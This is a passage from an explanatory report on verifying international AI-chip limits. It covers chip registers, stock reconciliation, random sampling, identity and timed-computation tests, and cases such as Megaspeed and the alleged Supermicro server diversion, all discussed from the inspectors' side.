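The goal in the running example is a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 H100-equivalents within a year, with a 5 per cent chance of flagging an honest state. All four numbers are illustrative. Ten thousand chips is the low end of Baker's assumption that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. It is also about the size below which satellites stop being reliable for finding covert facilities. That many chips could perform roughly 10^26 operations in a year. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, inspectors watching twenty honest states should expect to flag one a year on average.

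The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn material into bomb parts. For chips, the corresponding time is the length of the forbidden training run. If the limit were 10^26 operations, 10,000 chips would need about eleven months to reach it, so an inspectorate that noticed an abrupt diversion after a year would be slightly too late. At 10^25, it would need to notice within a month. At 10^24, it would have about three days, which is too short for annual or quarterly counts. Inspectors enforcing that limit would have to rely on cameras, sensors and their own constant presence, with the accounts as a backstop.

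Baker warns that inspectors who check each route out of the accounts separately should set a lower limit for each route than for the total, because undetected losses add up. If they tolerated just under 10,000 each of false failures, false scrappings, false losses and dummies, a state could take nearly 40,000 chips without setting off an alarm. Splitting a total limit of 10,000 evenly would allow 2,500 per route, but an uneven split may make more sense because some of these claims are much easier to check than others.

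### Why any fixed figure goes out of date

The strongest objection to a figure of 10,000 is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a fall of two-thirds a year in the computation needed, which is the slowest of the estimates Barnett reports in *The Closing Window* (2026). At the fastest estimated rate, a sixtyfold fall each year, about 170 chips could do a year from now what takes 10,000 today. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods. Without such restrictions, an inspectorate would have to lower its goal every year, and Barnett argues that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

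Stolen chips can also be used to run existing models. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so if the state has a copy of a dangerous model, the significant quantity might be one server. A copy is easy to hide, since the files of the largest openly released models come to about a terabyte, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. These chip accounts are therefore mainly a way to stop dangerous models from being made. They are much weaker against existing models, although a state would still need many chips to run thousands of copies at once.

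A thief could also spread a training run over several small sites, a technique called distributed training. If the technique improves, satellites would be even less likely to find the chips. That would not weaken chip accounting in the same way, because a diverted chip is missing from its declared slot wherever it has gone.

Chips break down and newer models overtake them, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. This helps the inspectorate to some extent, and Baker suggests that a state could store retired chips until they are unusable or obsolete, instead of having inspectors supervise their destruction. But ageing protects much less against a diverter who wants to cross a fixed compute limit than against one who wants to keep up with the frontier. An H100 that still works in 2030 will do as many operations a second as it did when it was new, so a treaty limit of 10^25 operations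 will be no harder to reach.

Newer chips are more powerful, so a thief needs fewer of them. In the diversion cases that Epoch AI collected, about 157,000 chips had the computing power of roughly 282,000 H100s. The detection goal should therefore be set in H100-equivalents, even though inspectors count chips. The two counts are the same in the running example only because all the chips are identical.

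### The register

An inspector can only look for a missing chip if a record shows where it should be. The declaration rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues cover the basic details. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register that also tracks ownership, with entries from the factory to the data centre to destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. To support the inspections described in the rest of this account, a register would need roughly the following fields.

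| Field | What it records | Why inspectors need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | serial numbers of the chip and its server | to tell one chip from another |
| Model | type and rated speed | to convert to H100-equivalents and recognise a weaker substitute |
| Owner | the company or agency, and whoever it bought the chip from | to match the entry with a sale |
| Location | site, rack, server and slot | to go and look |
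| Status | working, spare, in transit, failed, destroyed or lost | to know whether the chip should be there |
| History | date and evidence for every change | to check transfers and write-offs |
| Last check | date and method | to choose what to check next |

The identifier matters most. Scher and colleagues require serial numbers only where they exist, while Baker would require states to ensure that every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier. The manufacturer could assign each chip a digital identifier or add a physical one during production.

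States may object that a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Baker replies that nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

Some proposals would add a log of what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart consider a simple version in which data-centre operators list the main jobs, with the model involved and the size of each. They think a state could probably fake this log, for example by splitting one large training run into several entries that look harmless. The log would serve a different purpose from the register, which only has to show where the chips are.

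### Balancing the books

With the register in place, inspectors can calculate the number of missing chips at each site:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − certified destructions − accepted losses − chips present

For the country as a whole, arrivals are newly made or imported chips and departures are exports. Transfers between two declared sites cancel out if every departure has a matching arrival. Chips in transit need their own account, because otherwise each site's operator could claim that the other site has them.

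Suppose that the state starts with 1,000,000 chips and adds 100,000 during the year. It reports that 30,000 chips have failed, and inspectors certify the destruction of 22,000 of these. The other 8,000 are dead but still on the books, so inspectors should find

1,000,000 + 100,000 − 22,000 = 1,078,000 chips

of which 1,070,000 work. If the state has already thrown away some of the 8,000, the balance will show a shortage, even if the chips really were dead. That is harsh on a careless operator, but it gives every operator a reason to keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them.

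A site's chip count can match its register even when some of the listed chips are missing. Suppose the register lists 8,000 chips and inspectors count 8,000, but 50 of the identifiers they find are not on the list and 50 listed ones are absent. Comparing the identifiers would reveal 100 discrepancies that the totals hide. The operator may have swapped servers with another site and forgotten to report it, or it may have replaced stolen chips with hardware bought elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore compare lists of identifiers and never let a surplus at one place cancel a shortage at another without an explanation. If they have only totals, they should at least balance each model separately, because otherwise an operator could replace a fast chip with a slow one without changing the count.

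### The opening count

The balance detects only changes that occur after the first entry. Suppose the state owns 1,050,000 chips when the treaty starts, declares 1,000,000 and keeps the other 50,000 in an undeclared building. In the first year the books will show 1,078,000 chips and inspectors will find 1,078,000. The books and the count will also match every year after that, so the state can keep a hidden stock five times the detection goal without diverting a chip, forging a failure report or installing a dummy.

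So inspectors have to check the opening count against records from outside the state. Such records exist for several stages of a chip's production and sale. TSMC fabricates the processors and dominates packaging, the step that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply that memory. Each H100 uses five working stacks of it, so the memory makers' deliveries set a ceiling on the number of chips. Chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, also have sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these records to see who bought what. International inspectors could rely on spot checks of samples.

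Whether the state can tamper with these records depends on where the companies are. If China were the suspect, Nvidia's sales records and TSMC's output records would be beyond its control, but Huawei's records would not. If the United States were the suspect, Nvidia's records would be in doubt. Memory and packaging records are a useful cross-check because most of the firms that hold them are in South Korea and Taiwan, though these records cannot show where a finished chip went.

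Even honest records leave some chips unaccounted for. Suppose that chipmakers sold 1,030,000 H100s to buyers in the state, which declares 1,000,000 and says that the other 30,000 failed and were scrapped before the treaty existed. A loss of about 3 per cent over several years is not implausible, but inspectors could not verify it, because none of them saw the dead chips and no rule required owners to keep them. Those 30,000 chips are three times the detection goal. An inspectorate could set a cut-off date well before the treaty takes effect and ask owners to keep all broken chips from then on. It could also compare the claimed losses with those of similar owners elsewhere.

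Nobody could reconstruct the world's chip stock with 1 per cent accuracy today. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips, or about 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China with no named owner, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Fewer chips have been traced to a location, as Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house only about 15 per cent of the total.

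These totals probably count H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The number of physical chips would then be smaller, because many are faster than an H100. The stock has grown since.

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of an opening count, because no lawful import record connects them with the country where they end up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end of that range is 29 times the detection goal. Its researchers started from court cases and press investigations, which allege nearly 300,000, and then guessed what share of smuggling becomes public (between 10 and 80 per cent). They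 made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The two central estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about hidden activity.

An honest government might not know where these chips are, and a dishonest one could leave them off the register. Barnett warns that states could also build up a secret stock if they saw a treaty coming. They might also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to start looking for other countries' chips before any treaty takes effect. They also propose that governments buy chips, including broken ones, to give owners a reason to come forward.

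### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

A dispute over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, shows how hard it can be to reconcile chip imports with the chips physically present. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs, for at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Most of the other 50,000 seem to be newer models, so Epoch AI counts the missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

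Crypto News Navigator, which reposted parts of Bloomberg's report, says that the import figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the chips in those warehouses made up the difference, which is the information needed to close the balance.

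In December 2025, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Megaspeed said there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it followed all export rules. Nvidia said its own review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. They may be right, since customs records can count a shipment twice if it crosses two borders, and chips can wait in a warehouse for months until a data centre is ready. Epoch AI's model of the case also allows for the possibility that none of the chips were diverted.

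In November 2026, the US government confirmed its investigation of Megaspeed in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement does not announce any charges. Megaspeed has since begun an internal investigation, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026).

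The no-sell list may not have stopped the deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

Malaysia is now looking for the figure missing from the chip account. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export advanced American AI chips, and it never gave one to Speedmatrix. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether any of the imported chips later left the country. Customs records will not show exports that smugglers did not declare. A better test would be to compare the sellers' serial numbers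 with the chips in every server and crate. Almost a year after Bloomberg's report, nobody had published such a comparison.

Megaspeed had made no declaration under a treaty, so this was not diversion in the sense used here. But a compute inspectorate would start with the same kinds of record, and would face the same problem if it could see the sites but not the full list of what had arrived.

### Baker's scheme and its successors

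Yonadav Shavit briefly suggested in 2023 that inspectors could verify a register by picking identifiers at random and asking to see the chips. The first detailed proposal for verified chip accounts appears to be Baker's, from the same year. Baker wanted to find out whether methods from nuclear arms control could be used to verify chip accounts, and did not recommend the scheme as policy.

In Baker's scheme, states would declare every advanced AI chip to an international organisation, giving its location, technical specifications and identifier. They would also declare the machines that make the chips. Inspectors would then try to establish that few chips are in use at undeclared sites and that few chips at declared sites lack the required design features.

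To keep chips from reaching undeclared places, inspectors would monitor output and purchases at chip factories, film data centres and stores, and follow shipments. They would also visit sites to look for a random sample of registered chips. An operator could explain a missing chip by claiming that it had left the day before, so Baker proposes that sites be required to keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. As a second line of defence, inspectors would look for secret rooms at declared sites, use satellite images and purchase records to find undeclared sites, and demand access to suspicious buildings. They would also interview staff and collect tips.

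Baker counts at least five layers of defence against secret use of chips at undeclared places and three against tampering at declared ones. He estimates that several of these layers would each catch at least 90 per cent of attempts. The estimate is tentative and relies on the good record of similar methods in nuclear inspections, where few states seem to have tried to cheat in this way.

The cost of inspections looks bearable. Even with 2.5 billion chips in the world, Baker calculates that inspectors would need to examine only 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, he estimates that interrupted work would reduce world output by 0.006 per cent, about three times his estimate for nuclear inspections.

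Baker reasons that a chip at an undeclared site must either have come from secret production or have left a declared site. That is true only if owners declared every existing chip when the treaty began. A smuggled chip that was never registered fits neither case, and only the second line of defence could find it. Baker also discusses false reports of destruction but does not say how inspectors should treat chips that a state reports as failed or lost.

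Later proposals fill some of these gaps. The draft by Scher and colleagues does so with its sales records and its rule on broken chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds a documented chain of custody and random audits at a later stage, followed by on-chip features that could confirm the chips' location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, ask what the United States could do within about a year to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. Government officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks, and Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. If Megaspeed's suppliers and customs officers had kept one shared list of serial numbers from the beginning, the dispute over 50,000 chips might have been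 reduced to a search for particular machines.

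## Checking that the chips are present and real

Once inspectors have a list of identifiers, they can look for the machines. The running example has a million chips in 125,000 servers. At ten minutes a server, finding each one and reading its label would take about twelve person-years, not including any testing of the chips. Inspectors therefore check a random sample.

### Freezing the register and drawing the sample

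An inspection starts by freezing the register, because an operator who can still edit it can explain away missing chips. That day, the state gives the inspectors a complete copy, and they refuse any later correction that would remove a chip. The state can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that would change if anyone altered an entry. If the state has announced its transfers in advance, the separate account for chips in transit should list only transfers the inspectors already know about.

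The inspectors then draw identifiers at random. If the state could predict the draw, it would divert only chips that wouldn't be checked. It could also accuse the inspectors of choosing sites to spy on if they were able to control the draw. To prevent both problems, the two sides can use a standard cryptographic method in which each picks a secret number and publishes its hash, both reveal their numbers, and a computer uses the sum to make the draw. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the sum is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

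If the stock contains several chip models, inspectors should make a chip's chance of selection proportional to its rating. Company auditors similarly sample invoices in proportion to their value.

### How many chips to check

Suppose that d chips are missing from a stock of N, and inspectors draw n at random. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being drawn, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of being left out. The state escapes only if all d missing chips are left out, which has a chance of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of failure that the inspectorate is willing to accept, gives

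n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With a million chips and β at 5 per cent, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Chips missing | Share of the stock | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 29,500 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 950,000 |

If one chip in a hundred is missing, each check has a 99 per cent chance of failing to reveal the diversion, and the chance that all 300 checks fail is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that is missing, so inspectors would also need about 300 to detect the loss of 100,000 chips from ten million. The formula reproduces the range that Baker calculated for a world with 2.5 billion chips, if β is 10 per cent and the state has taken between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

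If all 300 chips checked are present and real, the missing share is probably below 1 per cent. More exactly, if 1 per cent or more were missing, a clean result would occur at most one time in twenty. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean checks, so 3,000 clean checks would lower it to 0.1 per cent. A clean result does not mean that any chips are missing, but it cannot rule out a theft below the limit.

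The calculation assumes that an inspector who checks a dummy always recognises it. If the test catches a dummy only half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks, or about 600. If it catches a dummy one time in ten, they need 3,000. This correction works only if the test fails at random. If a well-made shell passes a visual check every time, inspectors could look at all million chips and find none of those shells.

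Inspectors also need a larger sample if they set a separate limit for dummies. If they allot 2,500 of the 10,000 to that route, they would need about 1,200 checks.

Inspectors could spread the checks over the year, making 75 every three months, and an abrupt diversion at the start of the year would still face 300. But they would have only a 53 per cent chance of detecting it on any one visit, and a state that waited until midsummer would face only two visits that year, with a combined chance of 78 per cent. If the state took its 10,000 chips gradually over the year, inspectors would have an 85 per cent chance of detecting the diversion across the four visits, because fewer chips would be missing at the early ones. Detecting a diversion within a month, as a training limit of 10^25 operations would require, would take 300 checks every month, or 3,600 a year.

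### Getting in and finding the chips

The sample is small, but inspectors still have to travel widely. Suppose the state keeps its million chips at 100 sites of 10,000 each and empties one site completely. Inspectors who check 30 chips at each of ten sites will miss the empty one nine times out of ten. If they instead draw 300 identifiers from the whole register, the chips will be at about 95 sites, and the inspectors should visit all of them.

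Inspectors should announce the site as late as they can and hand over the identifiers only at the door. About three of the 300 will belong to diverted chips, so a state that received the identifiers a day early would only have to bring three servers back from the covert facility. If it knows only which site the inspectors will visit, it has to bring back every chip missing from that site. Nuclear inspectors already work with short notice. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, they need to give 24 hours' notice in most cases, and as little as two hours if they are already on the site.

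The operator then leads the inspectors to each slot on the list so they can find any missing chips. To find undeclared chips, inspectors should also pick slots at random as they walk through the hall and check that the register lists the chips there.

Some sampled chips will cause problems even if the state is honest. In the example, 8,000 dead chips are still in the records at the end of the year, so a sample of 300 will include about two of them, which will need the tests for failed chips described below. Staff also put chips in the wrong slots. If one chip in a thousand is misplaced, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 will not be where it should be. Inspectors can give the operator a few hours to find such a chip on the site, while one of them watches the exits.

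Inspectors cannot accept an explanation in place of a chip. An operator might say that a server is in the middle of a long training run, or in a room that is closed for repairs. If inspectors accepted up to five such excuses, a state that had diverted 10,000 chips could explain away every missing chip in the sample about 92 per cent of the time, because the sample would include only three of them on average. Even one permitted excuse raises the necessary sample from 300 to about 470.

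### The Supermicro servers

A criminal case in New York contains a detailed account of dummy AI servers. The case concerns export controls, but the defendants allegedly faced the same problem as someone cheating on a treaty: they had to show inspectors machines that were no longer there. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) sets out the charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department says that every fact it describes should be treated as an allegation, and the same applies to the account below. Sun has since pleaded guilty.

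According to the indictment, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the final user. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes before they continued to China. About $510 million worth took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that sum would buy about 16,000 chips, more than the detection goal in the running example. The real number is uncertain, because many of the servers may have held newer, more expensive chips, and an FBI official quoted in the release mentioned only "hundreds of servers".

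The buyer became one of Supermicro's fifteen largest customers, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, and compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. The indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), alleges that Liaw and Chang tried to get the holds lifted. It also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered.

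The defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers to show visiting auditors. The Department published photographs of replicas set up in a warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that during one audit, Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas while an auditor was away being entertained at the buyer's expense.

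Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department came to inspect the servers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck them on the replicas and their boxes, and packed everything in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

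Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. He did so under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, while Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*) and had not changed his plea by mid-November (The Straits Times, *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*). His trial has moved to March 2027 because a grand jury has demanded documents from Super Micro that might help his defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

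Supermicro is not a defendant and says it was deceived. In August it told investors that it had disciplined or dismissed several employees after an internal investigation, Fortune (2026) reported. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases and has complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

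Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two. But even if a jury acquits Liaw, the alleged method shows which checks a forger expects to face. The replicas were good enough to pass checks of boxes, stickers and photographs, but they would have failed as soon as anyone plugged one in and tried to run a calculation on it. A warehouse suits this kind of fraud because nobody expects a boxed server to be running. Inspectors should therefore unpack and start any boxed server in their sample, and never accept a photograph instead.

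The buyer's electricity supply might also have revealed the diversion. If the buyer had spent all $2.5 billion on H100s, it would have owned about 80,000 chips, which need about 80 megawatts to run. A grid connection of that size is harder to fake than a lease.

### Empty shells, missing parts and weaker chips

The IAEA sorts falsified items by how much is missing. An item with a gross defect is missing all or most of its declared material, one with a partial defect is missing some of it, and one with a bias defect is missing only a little. Inspectors need better instruments to detect smaller defects.

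For chips, the gross defect is an empty shell or a dead server, like the replicas in the Supermicro case. The partial defect is a server with some of its chips removed. The nearest thing to a bias defect is a weaker chip passed off as a stronger one. A server with such chips is complete and works, so inspectors will notice the substitution only if they measure its speed or verify its identity.

A state that replaces diverted chips with weaker working ones has to falsify more servers to gain the same computing power than one that leaves worthless decoys. Nvidia's older A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 32 per cent of an H100's speed. If the state puts undeclared A100s in place of H100s, its covert facility gains the H100s but loses the A100s, so each swap adds only 0.68 H100-equivalents. If it takes the A100s from another declared site, they will be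 missing there.

| Defect | What the state leaves in the rack | Servers it must falsify to gain 10,000 H100-equivalents | Servers inspectors must test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | empty shells | 1,250 | about 300 |
| Partial | servers with four of eight H100s | 2,500 | about 150 |
| Bias | servers with eight A100s | about 1,830 | about 205 |

The last column assumes that inspectors examine all eight positions in each server and that their test always detects the defect. A state could also take a single chip from each of 10,000 servers. About one server in twelve would then be incomplete, so inspectors would need to open only about 36.

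Nuclear inspectors check many items with a quick instrument and a few with a slow, precise one. Chip inspectors could likewise look inside 300 servers and run full tests on 205 of them.

### Comparing the tests

The tests below are in order of difficulty. The times are rough estimates for one server.

| Test | What it proves | How a state could fool it | Time and intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
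| Read the label | the right number is on the case | move or reprint the label | seconds; work continues |
| Weigh and open | the right number of parts is inside | add ballast; fit dead or weaker chips | half an hour; server off |
| Power on | the parts start and draw current | alter the software that reports the model; fit a heater | 15 minutes; server out of use |
| Cryptographic identity | the registered chip is giving the answers | pass the question to the real chip elsewhere; copy its key | minutes; needs a trusted list of keys |
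| Timed computing task | hardware with the declared speed and memory is at work | get help from other chips over a cable | minutes; owner must clear the memory |

Opening a server is worthwhile because it exposes empty shells and missing chips. To identify the silicon, an inspector has to remove the heat sink, the metal block that cools the chip, and may damage the chip in doing so. Even with the heat sink off, the inspector can't tell by looking whether an H100 works.

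When switched on, the server displays a model name, a serial number and a temperature, but this information comes from software that the operator controls. H100s also have counters that record how many operations they have performed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and considers these counters the weakest basis for metering chips against an adversary. The counters were designed for finding faults, and operators can access them through the chip's firmware. Readings from an inspector's own power meter are harder to fake, though a heating element can draw the same current as a chip.

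### Asking a chip to prove its identity

The cryptographic test relies on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer put inside the chip. A matching public key is available to anyone. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. Replaying an old signature fails because the number is different each time. Nvidia already builds such a key into every H100 so that customers who rent one can confirm it is genuine.

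The easiest way to cheat is to use a dummy with a network connection, which can forward the random number to the real chip at the covert facility and return its signature within a fraction of a second. Inspectors can prevent this by unplugging every cable except the power supply and testing the server in a room that blocks radio signals. They can also time the reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be, a method that some of the location signals discussed below also use.

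A state might also extract a chip's key and put it in a dummy. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. That standard is sensible for equipment that stays under inspection, but it offers less protection here, because the tampered chip would be at the covert facility and inspectors would see only the dummy. The inspectorate would have to rely on extraction being too slow and expensive to repeat for 10,000 chips, or add a test that a dummy with a copied key would fail.

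Inspectors also have to trust the list of public keys. If the United States were the suspect, Nvidia's list would be in doubt for the same reason as its sales records. Inspectors could make their own list by having every chip sign a message at the opening count, but this would not help if the manufacturer had secretly given two chips the same key.

### Timing a calculation

Inspectors can also give the server a calculation that only the declared hardware could finish in time. This can catch a dummy chip that holds a copied key, because the key does not make it faster. Multiplying two large tables of random numbers, called matrices, is a suitable task because AI chips are built for it.

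Suppose an inspector asks a chip to multiply two matrices, each with 100,000 rows and columns. This takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. An H100 would need 2 seconds at its top speed and about 3 seconds at a more realistic 70 per cent of that speed, while an A100 would need at least 6.4. A limit of 4 seconds would separate them. At 16 bits per number, the two matrices and the result take up 60 gigabytes, so the task also shows that most of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory is present. The inspector supplies only a short random seed, from which the chip generates both matrices, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance.

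The inspector does not need an H100 to check the result. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut. To test whether a matrix C really is A × B, pick a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compare

A × (B × r) with C × r

If C is correct, the two sides agree, apart from rounding. If C is wrong, they differ at least half the time, so after comparing them for twenty different columns, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is below one in a million. The twenty comparisons take about 10^12 operations, less than a thousandth of the original work, and a laptop can do them in a few minutes.

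The size of the result also makes it hard to cheat from a distance. The real chip could do the work at the covert facility, but it would have to send back 20 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a fast 10-gigabit connection. Cables inside a data centre are much faster, so inspectors still need to disconnect the server from its neighbours. They should also test all eight chips at once, or one real chip could produce the results for each of the eight in turn.

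The timed task measures how powerful the hardware is but doesn't identify the chip, so an unregistered H100 would pass. A slower device could pass the identity test if it held the missing chip's key. To pass both tests, a dummy would need that key and the speed of a real H100, and a state that had to leave an H100 behind for every H100 it took would gain nothing.

### What the tests cost the owner

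A chip in use may hold a customer's data or an unreleased model, and Baker expects chip users to fear that inspections could enable spying or sabotage. He thinks researchers would have to develop tests that protect secrets before states would agree to them, but notes that states have accepted inspectors and their equipment near sensitive nuclear sites. The timed task poses fairly little risk because the owner can read the test program and clear the memory beforehand, and keep the server off the network while the test runs.

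Each side also has reason to suspect the other's equipment. In arms control, one solution is for inspectors to bring several identical devices and let the host choose one to take apart and another to use in the inspection.

The tests would take up little computing time, even on pessimistic assumptions. If each of the 300 tests stopped a separate training run on 10,000 chips for an hour, the lost time would be 3 million chip-hours, or 0.03 per cent of the 8.8 billion that a million chips have in a year. Monthly inspections on the same scale would take up about 0.4 per cent. In practice, an operator could usually swap in a spare server and continue the run.

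### Chips that move ahead of the inspectors

A state can also show inspectors the same genuine chips at more than one site. Suppose it has diverted 100 chips from each of its 100 sites, and inspectors count one site a day. It keeps 100 of the diverted chips, in 13 servers, on a lorry. Every night, staff drive the lorry to the next site on the inspectors' route, install the servers, and give the chips the labels of those missing there. Every site passes its count while the other 9,900 chips run at the covert facility.

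An operator could hide missing chips by bringing in others from another site for the inspection, which nuclear inspectors call borrowing. In the Supermicro case, the same replicas allegedly stood in a warehouse for two checks, with their labels changed in between using a hair dryer. Borrowed chips would fail a check of cryptographic identity, because each chip can sign only with its own key. But some older chips may have no key, and inspectors who count by label can be fooled.

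One answer is to count all the sites at the same time. The state would then have to return all 10,000 chips at once. Eight-chip servers weigh about 130 kilograms each, so the state would have to move over 160 tonnes of equipment and install 1,250 servers within the notice period. The covert training run would stop in the meantime. But the inspectorate would need 100 teams on the same day.

Baker's rule that sites must keep each chip for a minimum time could be a cheaper way to stop sites from borrowing chips for inspections, if that time were longer than a full round of inspections. Suppose a round takes two weeks and every chip has to stay where it is for at least thirty days after it arrives. No chip could then lawfully be at two sites in the same round, so inspectors who found the same chip at two sites would have caught a violation. They would need to recognise the chip by its key or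 by a tag of their own that breaks when removed. If the state claimed an emergency transfer during the round, inspectors would treat the chip as missing until it had passed its tests at the new site.

Operators would lose some freedom to move servers to where demand is highest. The burden seems modest, since the draft by Scher and colleagues already requires them to wait 14 days for each transfer.

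Neither remedy stops a state from bringing diverted chips back to the declared site for the count and taking them away afterwards. If it did this four times a year and lost two days each time, its covert facility would still run for 98 per cent of the year. Unannounced inspections make this harder, because the chips would have to be kept within a few hours of the declared site. Inspectors also need seals and cameras on the doors between counts to close the gap.

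## Watching chips between counts and in transit

A clean count on 1 January shows only that the chips were in their slots that day. Inspectors could count more often, but detecting an abrupt diversion within a month would take 3,600 checks a year. They could instead collect evidence that nothing has left the building since the last count. Nuclear inspectors call unbroken evidence of this kind continuity of knowledge. While it lasts, the 300 checks made in January remain valid in June, and inspectors only have to track chips arriving and leaving.

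### How the IAEA uses seals and cameras

The IAEA seals containers and doors and films the area around them. Its oldest common seal is a two-part metal cap that snaps shut over the ends of a wire. An inspector removes the cap at the next visit, and technicians compare the marks inside it with photographs taken before it was issued. Newer seals use a loop of optical fibre. One electronic type sends pulses of light around the loop and records the time of every opening, so inspectors can check each opening against the operator's log.

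Inspectors examine a container's walls and lid as well as its seal, because someone could cut a hole in the container and leave the seal intact. They put their own cameras and recorders in tamper-evident enclosures, whose surfaces show any attempt to drill or open them. The cameras take a picture every few minutes, an interval too short for anyone to remove the material between pictures. Each picture carries a digital signature, and a battery takes over if the power fails. Where a loss would matter most, the IAEA prefers two devices that fail for different reasons, such as a seal and a camera.

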